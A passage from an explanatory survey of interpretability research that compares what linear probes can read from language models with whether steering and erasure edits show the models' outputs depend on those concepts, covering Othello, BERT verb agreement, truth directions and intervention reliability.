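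The same paper introduces a measure that takes the rest of the network into account. It starts from the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the vectors at a layer, and computes the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the directions a probe uses. The score is the log₂ ratio of this share to the average share for the same number of random directions. For example, a part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions in Pythia-410M's 1,024-dimensional space, and 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% on average. If the probe's directions captured 6%, the score would be log₂(6/1.5) = 2. Concept Energy, the final measure, is this score minus the score for a probe trained on random labels.

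A high Concept Energy means that small changes along a concept's directions have an unusually large effect on the loss. For 11 of 12 properties in Pythia-410M, and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy first peaked before decodability rose most steeply. This suggests that training often acts on a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read.

But the order depends on how one dates the events. If one uses the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy has accumulated, that point comes first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. The paper also warns against treating the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept, because a probe's directions may include correlated properties and the loss may be sensitive to those instead.

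Fully trained models also differ from one another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares how well linear directions identify an item's parent category with how well edits along those directions control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the directions often identified the category with reasonable accuracy, but the edits had only weak effects on predictions. A result about where a concept matters in one model may therefore not apply to another, even when the concept is readable in both.

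### Logical validity and the answer "yes"

A model's logits can also reflect a concept that its answers never reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each had premises and a possible conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half were copies with one change that made them invalid, such as an added negation.

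The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its vectors distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The probe did little better than chance in the first few layers and reached an AUC of about 0.95 by layer 16.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logits. The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever it is above zero. For example, the model would answer "yes" to both a valid conclusion with a margin of 6 and an invalid one with a margin of 4. With a threshold of 5 instead of zero, both answers would be right.

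Something close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B, where the margin distinguished the two kinds of conclusion with an AUC of 0.887 but averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead brought the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%.

The probe's advantage over the margin was therefore much smaller than its advantage over the answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe barely outperformed the margin, with an AUC of 0.989 compared with 0.980. A different problem with that model was that 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies gave neither "yes" nor "no".

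A researcher who compares a probe only with the model's final answers may mistake a badly placed threshold for a concept that never reaches the output. But the comparison does not prove that validity itself determines the margin. The margin could depend on something correlated with validity, such as how plausible the conclusion sounds.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that in plots of Qwen2.5-32B's vectors, the direction from "invalid" to "valid" was roughly parallel to the direction from "false" to "true", so a probe for one could easily respond to the other. The plots used the model's own judgements as labels, so they show how the model separated its answers, including the wrong ones.

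Villuri and colleagues included tests that make plausibility a less likely explanation. Their probe still had an AUC of about 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones. They also gave the model a list of an ant's movements and asked whether the ant had reached a stated position. The false positions were correct answers to other problems, so a position alone did not indicate whether it was true. On short paths, the AUC was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the margin. On longer paths, neither was much above chance. With plausibility removed, the probe could still read more than reached the logits, but the information was much weaker.

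### Causal direction and the form of the question

The form of a question can also determine whether a readable distinction affects the answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions where the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. For example, a prompt might describe a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own "yes" or "no" was right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

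Changing the answer format closed most of this gap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.8% when it had to choose between two labelled options, one for each causal direction, compared with 26.3% on a yes-or-no question. The output can therefore reflect the causal direction when the question is put differently. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" did not help, so those two words were not the only problem.

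Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model used the direction they had found. They derived it from pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. In Qwen2.5-7B, projecting out the direction at layer 27 reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%. Projecting out a random direction had almost no effect.

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the direction to capture the difference between such pairs, so removing it would naturally make the pairs more alike. Erasing the label with LEACE reduced the difference by only 22%. Most of the original effect may therefore have come from something other than the answer, such as the question's word order.

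Moving the vector along the direction by as much as two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the entire last-token vector from a matching commonsense question had a larger effect, correcting 57% of 42 wrong answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so copying this vector at layer 27 comes close to copying the other question's answer.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in their main comparison were partly confounded with the question's format. On more carefully controlled questions, which distinguished a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared. Probes trained on one way of phrasing the questions also averaged only 67% on others. The gap is probably real for the original questions, but it is uncertain how much of it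 concerns causal direction.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes another case in which a linear probe succeeded and steering failed, this time in Gemma. It leaves open whether the failure is specific to that model or to tasks with numerical answers.

### Different circuits for a probe and for the next token

These gaps may arise because a model uses different computations to encode a concept and to choose its next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested this by tracing which parts of a model contributed to each. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a block adds to the residual stream instead of their own input. They could then trace each feature's contribution to a number computed later in the network.

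Researchers usually trace contributions to the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to a probe's score, then compared the two sets of features. For each prompt, they removed the features that appeared only in the probe's circuit, only in the next token's circuit, or in both. The table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B and the percentage of prompts where its most likely next token changed.

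| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, many features contributed to the probe's score without determining the next token. For example, if a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and continues with "The platform", the model may predict "removed". Tracing that prediction would not necessarily reveal how the model represented the abuse.

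The last row shows substantial overlap between the circuits, though Palit and colleagues describe them as separable. Removing the shared features lowered both probe scores more than removing the probe-only features did, and it often changed the next token. The overlap was especially important for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness did not change the probe's score, so this is no evidence of a separate encoding circuit.

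The way the features were selected also makes some separation likely. The probe-only group excludes features that the tracing method had identified as important for the next token, so removing the group should leave that token unchanged. The experiment is a useful check that the tracing works, and it identifies features that can affect a probe without affecting the next token. But a concept may influence the reply later on. In the harassment example, the next token might stay the same while the model's recommendation, several sentences later, depends on whether it recognised the message as abusive.

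## When does separable structure drive the output?

Separable structure drives the output most clearly when a model cannot do its task without the concept. In three experiments, researchers edited a model's vectors along directions that separate two classes, and the output changed as expected if the model used the concept. A network trained on the board game Othello predicted moves that would be legal on the edited board. BERT became more likely to choose the wrong form of a verb, and a LLaMA model labelled false statements as true. Newer studies compare dozens of concepts and give some idea of what makes such edits succeed.

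### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network was never given the board or the rules, but after training, the move it predicted as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

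Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but at least 25% of the time on the random one. Although a flexible probe may compute the answer itself, this difference shows that training had clearly made the board easier to decode.

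Suppose a row reads empty, white, black, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. The researchers wanted to know whether the network would stop predicting the move if they changed the disc's colour only in the network's vectors.

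They made the change by gradient descent. Training a probe normally means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss. Here they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the vector instead:

new h = h − a × ∇L(h),

where L is the probe's loss if the edited board is the right answer, and a is the step size. They edited the vector for the latest move at layer 4, let the next layer run, edited the result, and continued in this way to the last layer. A single edit would probably have failed, because later layers also take in unedited vectors from earlier moves.

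If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Every illegal move among the N predictions means that a legal one is missing, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the predictions were entirely right in at least 94% of cases. In another 1,000 positions, no legal game could reach the edited board, so the network could not have memorised its legal moves. The edit still reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

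The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours and empty was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with at most 75.0% for black, white and empty. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so separating black from white is like separating one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other, which no single straight line can do.

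The researchers could edit the model's representation of the board by adding these directions to the residual stream. They added a multiple of the "mine" direction at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and added the "empty" direction to remove a disc.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
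|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is about as strong as evidence for dependence gets, because the edit had to produce the right set of moves, which is a much harder test than shifting the logit of one word. The probe's own direction also worked well for steering. This may be partly because the games were random, which leaves fewer accidental correlations for a probe to exploit than games between people with a strategy would.

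The network probably does not rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues often found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. But editing the board in 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a smaller version of the network, with a single layer, that predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. The board is about as readable after this layer as after the first layer of the eight-layer network, but the smaller network does not use this information to choose moves. This is probably because only the output step remains, and it can only add up contributions from separate squares, whereas a move's legality depends on how several squares combine. Four layers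 were enough to get results like those of the full network.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to the game in several other language models. Probes can show whether those models represent the board, but showing that their output depends on that representation would also require edits like these.

### The verb and its subject

In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater". The words "that the officers love" form a relative clause, which describes the skater and has its own verb. A model that treated the main verb as part of this clause would make it agree with "officers" and choose "are".

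In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used this to test BERT. They hid the verb and edited the vector at its position to resemble the vector of a word inside the clause. They first used INLP, the erasure method from the amnesic probing experiments, to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. They then reflected the vector to the other side of each boundary instead of removing these directions. In the fruit and tool example, this would move "hammer" from (−2, 2) to (2, 2). They also multiplied the reflected part by four, which would give (8, 2).

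The edit did not target the number of the verb or either noun. Ravfogel and colleagues found the directions using only past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to include number. If the edit changed BERT's choice between "is" and "are", this was probably because BERT uses the clause boundary to decide which noun the verb agrees with.

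Without any edit, the probability of the wrong form was 8% on average. Moving the verb's vector into the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7. Moving the vector further outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but the probability was already so low that there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the probability of the wrong form by up to 16 points.

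The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as English grammar predicts. Reflecting the vector along eight random directions had very small effects with no consistent pattern. This selectivity is more persuasive than the size of the effect. Even after the most harmful edit, BERT gave the correct form a probability of almost 80% on average, so the edit either missed part of the information or changed only one of several things that BERT uses.

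Probes could detect at every layer whether a word was inside a relative clause, but the edits had the predicted effect only at layers 5 to 8 of 12. In a 24-layer version of BERT, the edits worked at layers 12 to 17.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used INLP to erase number from BERT's vectors. BERT had to choose the form of a hidden verb in sentences from Wikipedia. Erasing number from the noun's vector made its choices worse only at layers up to 8, and erasing it at the verb's position did so only after layer 9. But a probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, so singular and plural nouns were still cleanly separated in the last few layers, where BERT's choice of verb no longer depended on that separation.

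Information about a noun's grammatical number must reach the verb's position through attention. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they blocked attention from every word to the noun, it fell by up to about 40 points. Much of the information therefore reached the verb's position through other words, so examining only the direct link would have underestimated the noun's influence.

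BERT also represents number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions at the verb's position, did no harm. This is evidence that general damage from INLP did not cause the drop in accuracy. A successful probe can also mislead, since a single linear probe could read number from nouns and verbs together almost perfectly, but erasing the directions found this way had little effect at the verb's position.

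### True and false statements

Truth is more abstract than the owner of a disc or the number of a noun. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied it with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They prompted LLaMA-2 models with statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement for the model to label.

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where the model holds this information. One prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and another with the claim that Toronto is. Copying vectors from one run into the other changed the model's answer when the vectors were at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The vectors at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. They therefore edited the vectors at the end of the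 statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but does not yet have to label it.

They compared the direction of a trained probe (logistic regression) with the mean difference between true and false statements. The directions came from statements about cities, but the test used statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of making false statements look true is

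(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. If D were 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raised D for false statements to 0.42, the score would be 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. A similar formula gives the effect of making true statements look false.

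| Model | Texts used to find the direction | False to true: probe | False to true: mean difference | True to false: probe | True to false: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Cities, with and without "not" | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cities | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
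| LLaMA-2-70B | Cities, with and without "not" | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Likely and unlikely text | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference had a far larger effect than the trained probe's direction, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark attribute this gap to training, which tilts the probe's direction to cancel unrelated variation, as the Fisher discriminant does.

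The size of the edits may explain part of the gap. The researchers scaled each edit so that the probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. If the cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference is c, the probe's edit is c times as long as the mean difference and covers only c² of the distance along it. With a cosine of 0.5, it would cover a quarter. A longer edit along the probe's direction might have worked better. In the larger model the gap was much smaller, and for statements about cities the probe's edit was slightly better than the mean difference at making true statements look false.

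Truth may not fully explain these effects, as the rows for likely and unlikely text show. These texts were not factual statements and differed only in whether the last token was likely according to the model. The mean difference between them still had an effect of 0.70 in one direction and 0.54 in the other in the smaller model. Among the Spanish statements, truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95), so an edit that makes a statement look probable can be mistaken for one that makes it look true. Adding statements with "not" should weaken this correlation, because "Paris is not in France" is false although "France" is the likely continuation. With these statements included, the effects were 0.85 and 0.97, stronger than the effects of likelihood alone.

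True and false statements can also be separable along a direction that does not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y" statements. A direction found from only one of these sets would have labelled true statements in the other as false, and false ones as true. In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated in the same direction, which suggests that larger models have a more general representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark tested only LLaMA-2 models, and because their statements were simple, they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

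### Why the last layer is a special case

In each of these experiments, the model needed the concept for its task, and the successful edits were made before the model had finished using the concept. The researchers also knew in advance which answers should change. They chose promising cases, so we cannot infer from these experiments how often a separable concept drives the output.

For concepts that directly determine the next token, separability at the last layer follows from correct behaviour. Suppose a model always prefers "Europe" to "Asia" after one set of prompts and "Asia" to "Europe" after another. The logit difference

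h · (u(Europe) − u(Asia))

is positive for every prompt in the first set and negative for every prompt in the second. This is a flat boundary, with w = u(Europe) − u(Asia) and b = 0. The output also depends on where the vector lies along w, because moving it far enough in the opposite direction makes the model prefer "Asia".

This guarantee covers only one boundary. The same prompts may also be separable along other directions, for example, if one set mentions French names and the other Japanese names. Moving the final vector along those directions might not change the answer.

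This guarantee does not hold at earlier layers. The remaining layers are nonlinear, so they can separate classes that are not yet separable, as they did with the negated adjectives in Leung's experiment. Later layers can also leave a separation unused, as BERT's last layers did with the noun's number.

The argument also does not apply to a concept that doesn't correspond to particular words in the answer. For BERT to choose between "is" and "are", its final vector has to separate singular from plural, but it need not encode whether the verb is inside a relative clause. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, truth corresponded to two tokens only because the prompt asked for TRUE or FALSE. In an ordinary conversation, truth might have a slight effect on many words or no effect on any.

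### Which concepts respond to steering?

If closeness to the output matters, it should predict which concepts researchers can steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this with 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". At each layer, Billa used the logit lens to measure a concept's linear accessibility, which is how often the correct answer ranked first. Billa then steered by adding the mean difference between the two classes and measured how much the probability of the target word rose.

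In each of the five models Billa used, concepts with a higher peak accessibility across layers tended to have a larger maximum steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, accessibility for the continent of a place reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. The table gives some of the results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept | Highest accessibility | Largest rise in probability |
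|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Big or small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Loud or quiet | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The measure is good at identifying concepts that this kind of steering will not affect. It is less reliable at ranking the others, at least in small models. Among the twelve concepts in Gemma-2-2B with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.52, which could be chance with so few concepts. The correlation was still about 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

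Billa reports inconsistent accessibility scores for parity (whether a number is even or odd). The main text gives a score below 0.05 and uses parity as an example of a concept that is neither accessible nor steerable, but the detailed results for Gemma-2-2B give 0.265. Steering had almost no effect, so parity in Gemma is an exception to the rule that accessible concepts are steerable. Billa explains this exception by passing the mean-difference vector itself through the output step. The target word ranked third out of roughly 256,000 tokens for continents but below 13,000th for parity, so adding the parity vector mostly raised the logits of unrelated tokens.

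The overall correlation is partly built into the method. If the logit lens can already decode the answer at a layer, the vector there is close to the form the output step uses, so adding the mean difference is almost the same as adding to the answer's logit directly. The correlation is useful for choosing where to steer, but it provides little evidence about how the model computed the answer at earlier layers.

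The results depended strongly on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, decoding with the logit lens gave no correct answers in the first 16 of 26 layers. Adding a vector meant to turn London into Paris had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa also reports that trained linear probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, although steering at early layers did nothing. This may be weaker evidence of separation without dependence than it looks, because the accuracy may be inflated. For sequences such as days and months, the target was "November", which was the answer to only 10 of the 433 prompts. If the probe had to distinguish these from the rest, as Billa's explanation implies, always guessing "not November" would have been right 97.7% of the time.

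According to Billa, researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that 171 emotion concepts correspond to linear directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these directions affect the model's behaviour. The directions were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Separable structure can therefore affect the output of models far larger than those in most of these experiments.

The results differ for images. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Linear probes throughout its language model could identify what a picture showed. For 50 random pairs of classes, the researchers added the mean difference between their activations at every image position. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the object.

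Steering worked best at early layers and weakened at later ones. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the later layers no longer use the image positions. When they set all the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time, doing so after layer 12 had almost no effect on how coherent the descriptions were. Coherence is a weak test, because a coherent description can still be of the wrong object, but the decline in steering also supports their explanation.

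They also tried steering with the difference between the output vectors of the two class names, the direction that changes the choice between those words at the last layer. At the image positions, this worked no better than a random direction, which limits how far Billa's result generalises. The vectors at image positions affect the answer only through attention, so they must be in a form that attention can use, and that form need not resemble the words of the answer.

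### Do the examples agree on a direction?

Even at the right layer, a mean difference may describe few of the examples it came from. Suppose the vectors in one pair of prompts differ by (1, 0.1) and those in another differ by (1, −0.1). The mean difference is (1, 0), and its cosine with each pair's difference is 0.995. If the pairs instead differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is still (1, 0), but the cosine is only 0.32. Adding (1, 0) to the first vector in a pair makes nearly the whole change in the first case but only a small part of it in the second.

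In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested whether this agreement matters in practice, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also for those where the two classes were better separated along the steering direction.

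The second result is direct evidence that separation can be informative, but it concerns separation along the mean difference, which is a stricter condition than being separable by some boundary.

Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour may have no single correct direction. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across behaviours, so another factor, such as how strongly the model already prefers one answer, could contribute to both poor agreement and poor steering.

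### Categories and their parents

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares reading and steering across a wide range of categories, such as countries within regions and species within larger groups. It tests four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using only facts that the models got right. To test steering, the researchers took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the vector for "Paris" at every layer, and added the direction for Germany. The edit succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

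| Domain | Correct category read, range over models | Successful edits, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70–0.77 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Persons | 0.85–0.92 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organisations | 0.90–0.98 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Organisms | 0.75–0.90 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Research topics | 0.53–0.69 | 0.12–0.19 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.5. Readable categories tended to be easier to steer, but there were large exceptions. For example, Qwen3 14B had a reading score of 0.80 for organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits worked 56% of the time on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length, so the size of the edits alone does not explain their success.

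The method for finding the directions probably helped. Most probes use only the vectors and their labels. Here, the researchers used gradients to measure how a small change in the vector for "Paris" changes the model's later vector for "France". They averaged these gradients into a linear map and inverted it to get a direction for each category, so the directions reflect how the later layers respond. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method beat a standard linear classifier at both reading (0.75 compared with 0.55) and steering (0.56 compared with 0.35).

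A map learned from one domain could often identify categories in another, but steering edits based on it rarely worked there. A direction that separates categories in many domains may therefore look like a general concept even when the model's output depends on something more specific.

Some edits had consequences that the researchers had not built in. When they edited the vector for the city of Tiberias so that the model would place it in Morocco instead of Israel, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region, and Africa above Asia as its continent. This suggests that the edit changed more than the probability of one word. But in Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was on another continent, the edits changed the country in only 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent often changed when the country did not, so the model cannot always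 have derived the continent from the new country.

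## How can an intervention give the wrong answer?

An intervention can change a model's output even though the model does not normally use the concept, and it can leave the output unchanged even though the model does. False positives usually occur because the edit changes more than the concept, or because it creates a vector that would never otherwise occur in the model. False negatives occur when the edit leaves some of the information about the concept in place, or when later layers offset the edit's effect. There are checks for most of these errors, but none detects all of them.

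### Edits that are too large

Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs the amount by which a vector's first number exceeds 10, or zero if it doesn't. In the fruit and tool example, the first numbers range from −4 to 4, so no fruit or tool activates this unit. Moving "hammer" from (−2, 2) to (2, 2) doesn't activate it either. But adding 20 to the original first number gives (18, 2), and the unit outputs 8. A researcher who tried only the large edit would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to the difference between fruits and tools.

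Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that interventions can create internal vectors that no input could produce. Such vectors do not occur in training, so a model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

A dose–response curve would reveal the error in this example. To make one, the researcher repeats the edit at many strengths and plots the change in the output. An effect that appears only when the edit is much larger than the usual distance between fruits and tools is poor evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the concept. Edits of equal size in random directions are a good control for general damage, but they would probably not reveal this error, because a random edit in a space with many dimensions hardly changes the first number.

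Researchers can also check whether the model still writes coherently and whether its predictions on unrelated text stay the same, because an edit that makes a model repeat one word will change its answer to almost any question. Sadeghi and Becker guarded against this by comparing steering directions only at strengths that had the same effect on neutral sentences.

### Edits that miss the concept or change another one

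In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how well an edit works as intended. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. An incomplete edit can cause a false negative, and an unselective one can cause a false positive. The researchers measure completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

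Suppose we try to remove the distinction between singular and plural from a vector. After a complete removal, a validation probe should give each a probability of 50%. If it gives "plural" 80%, it is 30 points away from this target, out of a possible 50, so the completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose a probe for some other concept gave a probability of 90% before the edit and 70% after it. The largest possible change would have been 90 points, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two:

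2 × 0.4 × 0.78 / (0.4 + 0.78) ≈ 0.53.

The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is low if either is low, so an edit that does almost nothing gets a poor score despite its high selectivity. If the edit replaces "singular" with "plural" instead of removing the distinction, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural".

The researchers tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other concept was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". The table shows the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

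| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | Replaces the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three methods based on the gradient of a nonlinear probe | Replace the value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP (linear) | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear) | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to make a model represent verbs as if they were inside relative clauses. Here AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, so the large gap between their results comes from replacing the concept's value instead of removing it.

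No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. This suggests that BERT encodes number less linearly in the earlier layers, where a linear edit would miss some of the information. In the extreme case, each of two classes occupies a pair of diagonally opposite corners of a square. Both classes then have the same average, so a linear eraser such as LEACE removes nothing, and a nonlinear readout can still distinguish them. Running a nonlinear probe on the edited vectors would show that the information is still there.

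The low scores for removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. Every English noun in these sentences is singular or plural, so the validation probes were trained only on vectors that encode number, and their predictions for vectors with number erased may not mean much. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with removal itself. That seems fair for tests of behaviour, because BERT's later layers weren't trained on such vectors either.

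High selectivity does not rule out damage to concepts that nobody measured. The framework covered only one other concept here, whereas an edit in a real model could affect hundreds. Random directions are again a weak control. Measuring the concepts most likely to be damaged is more informative. In Kumar and colleagues' example, that would mean measuring profession after erasing gender.

Canby and colleagues also varied the strength of each edit. The gradient methods could reduce BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. These stronger edits were almost complete, but they also changed the other noun's number much more. A researcher who chose the strength with the largest effect on the output would therefore have chosen an edit that was poor evidence about the subject's number.

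*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT, and to the small Pythia-70M. On the same kind of Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia. A new method, which needs no probe, moves the vector in whichever direction most increases the logit of the desired verb relative to that of the original verb. Its reliability was higher, at 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia.

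This is a good way to change an output, but it cannot test whether the output depends on a concept. At the last layer, where Khorasani and colleagues made their edits, the direction for changing "is" to "are" is u(are) − u(is). A large enough step along it will always make "are" more likely than "is", whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number. The reliability scores also come from probes on the edited vectors, not from the model's output. The comparison includes no method that removes a concept.

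### Activating a pathway that is normally inactive

Copying a vector's component along one direction from another run can change the model's output even when copying the whole vector does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how this happens.

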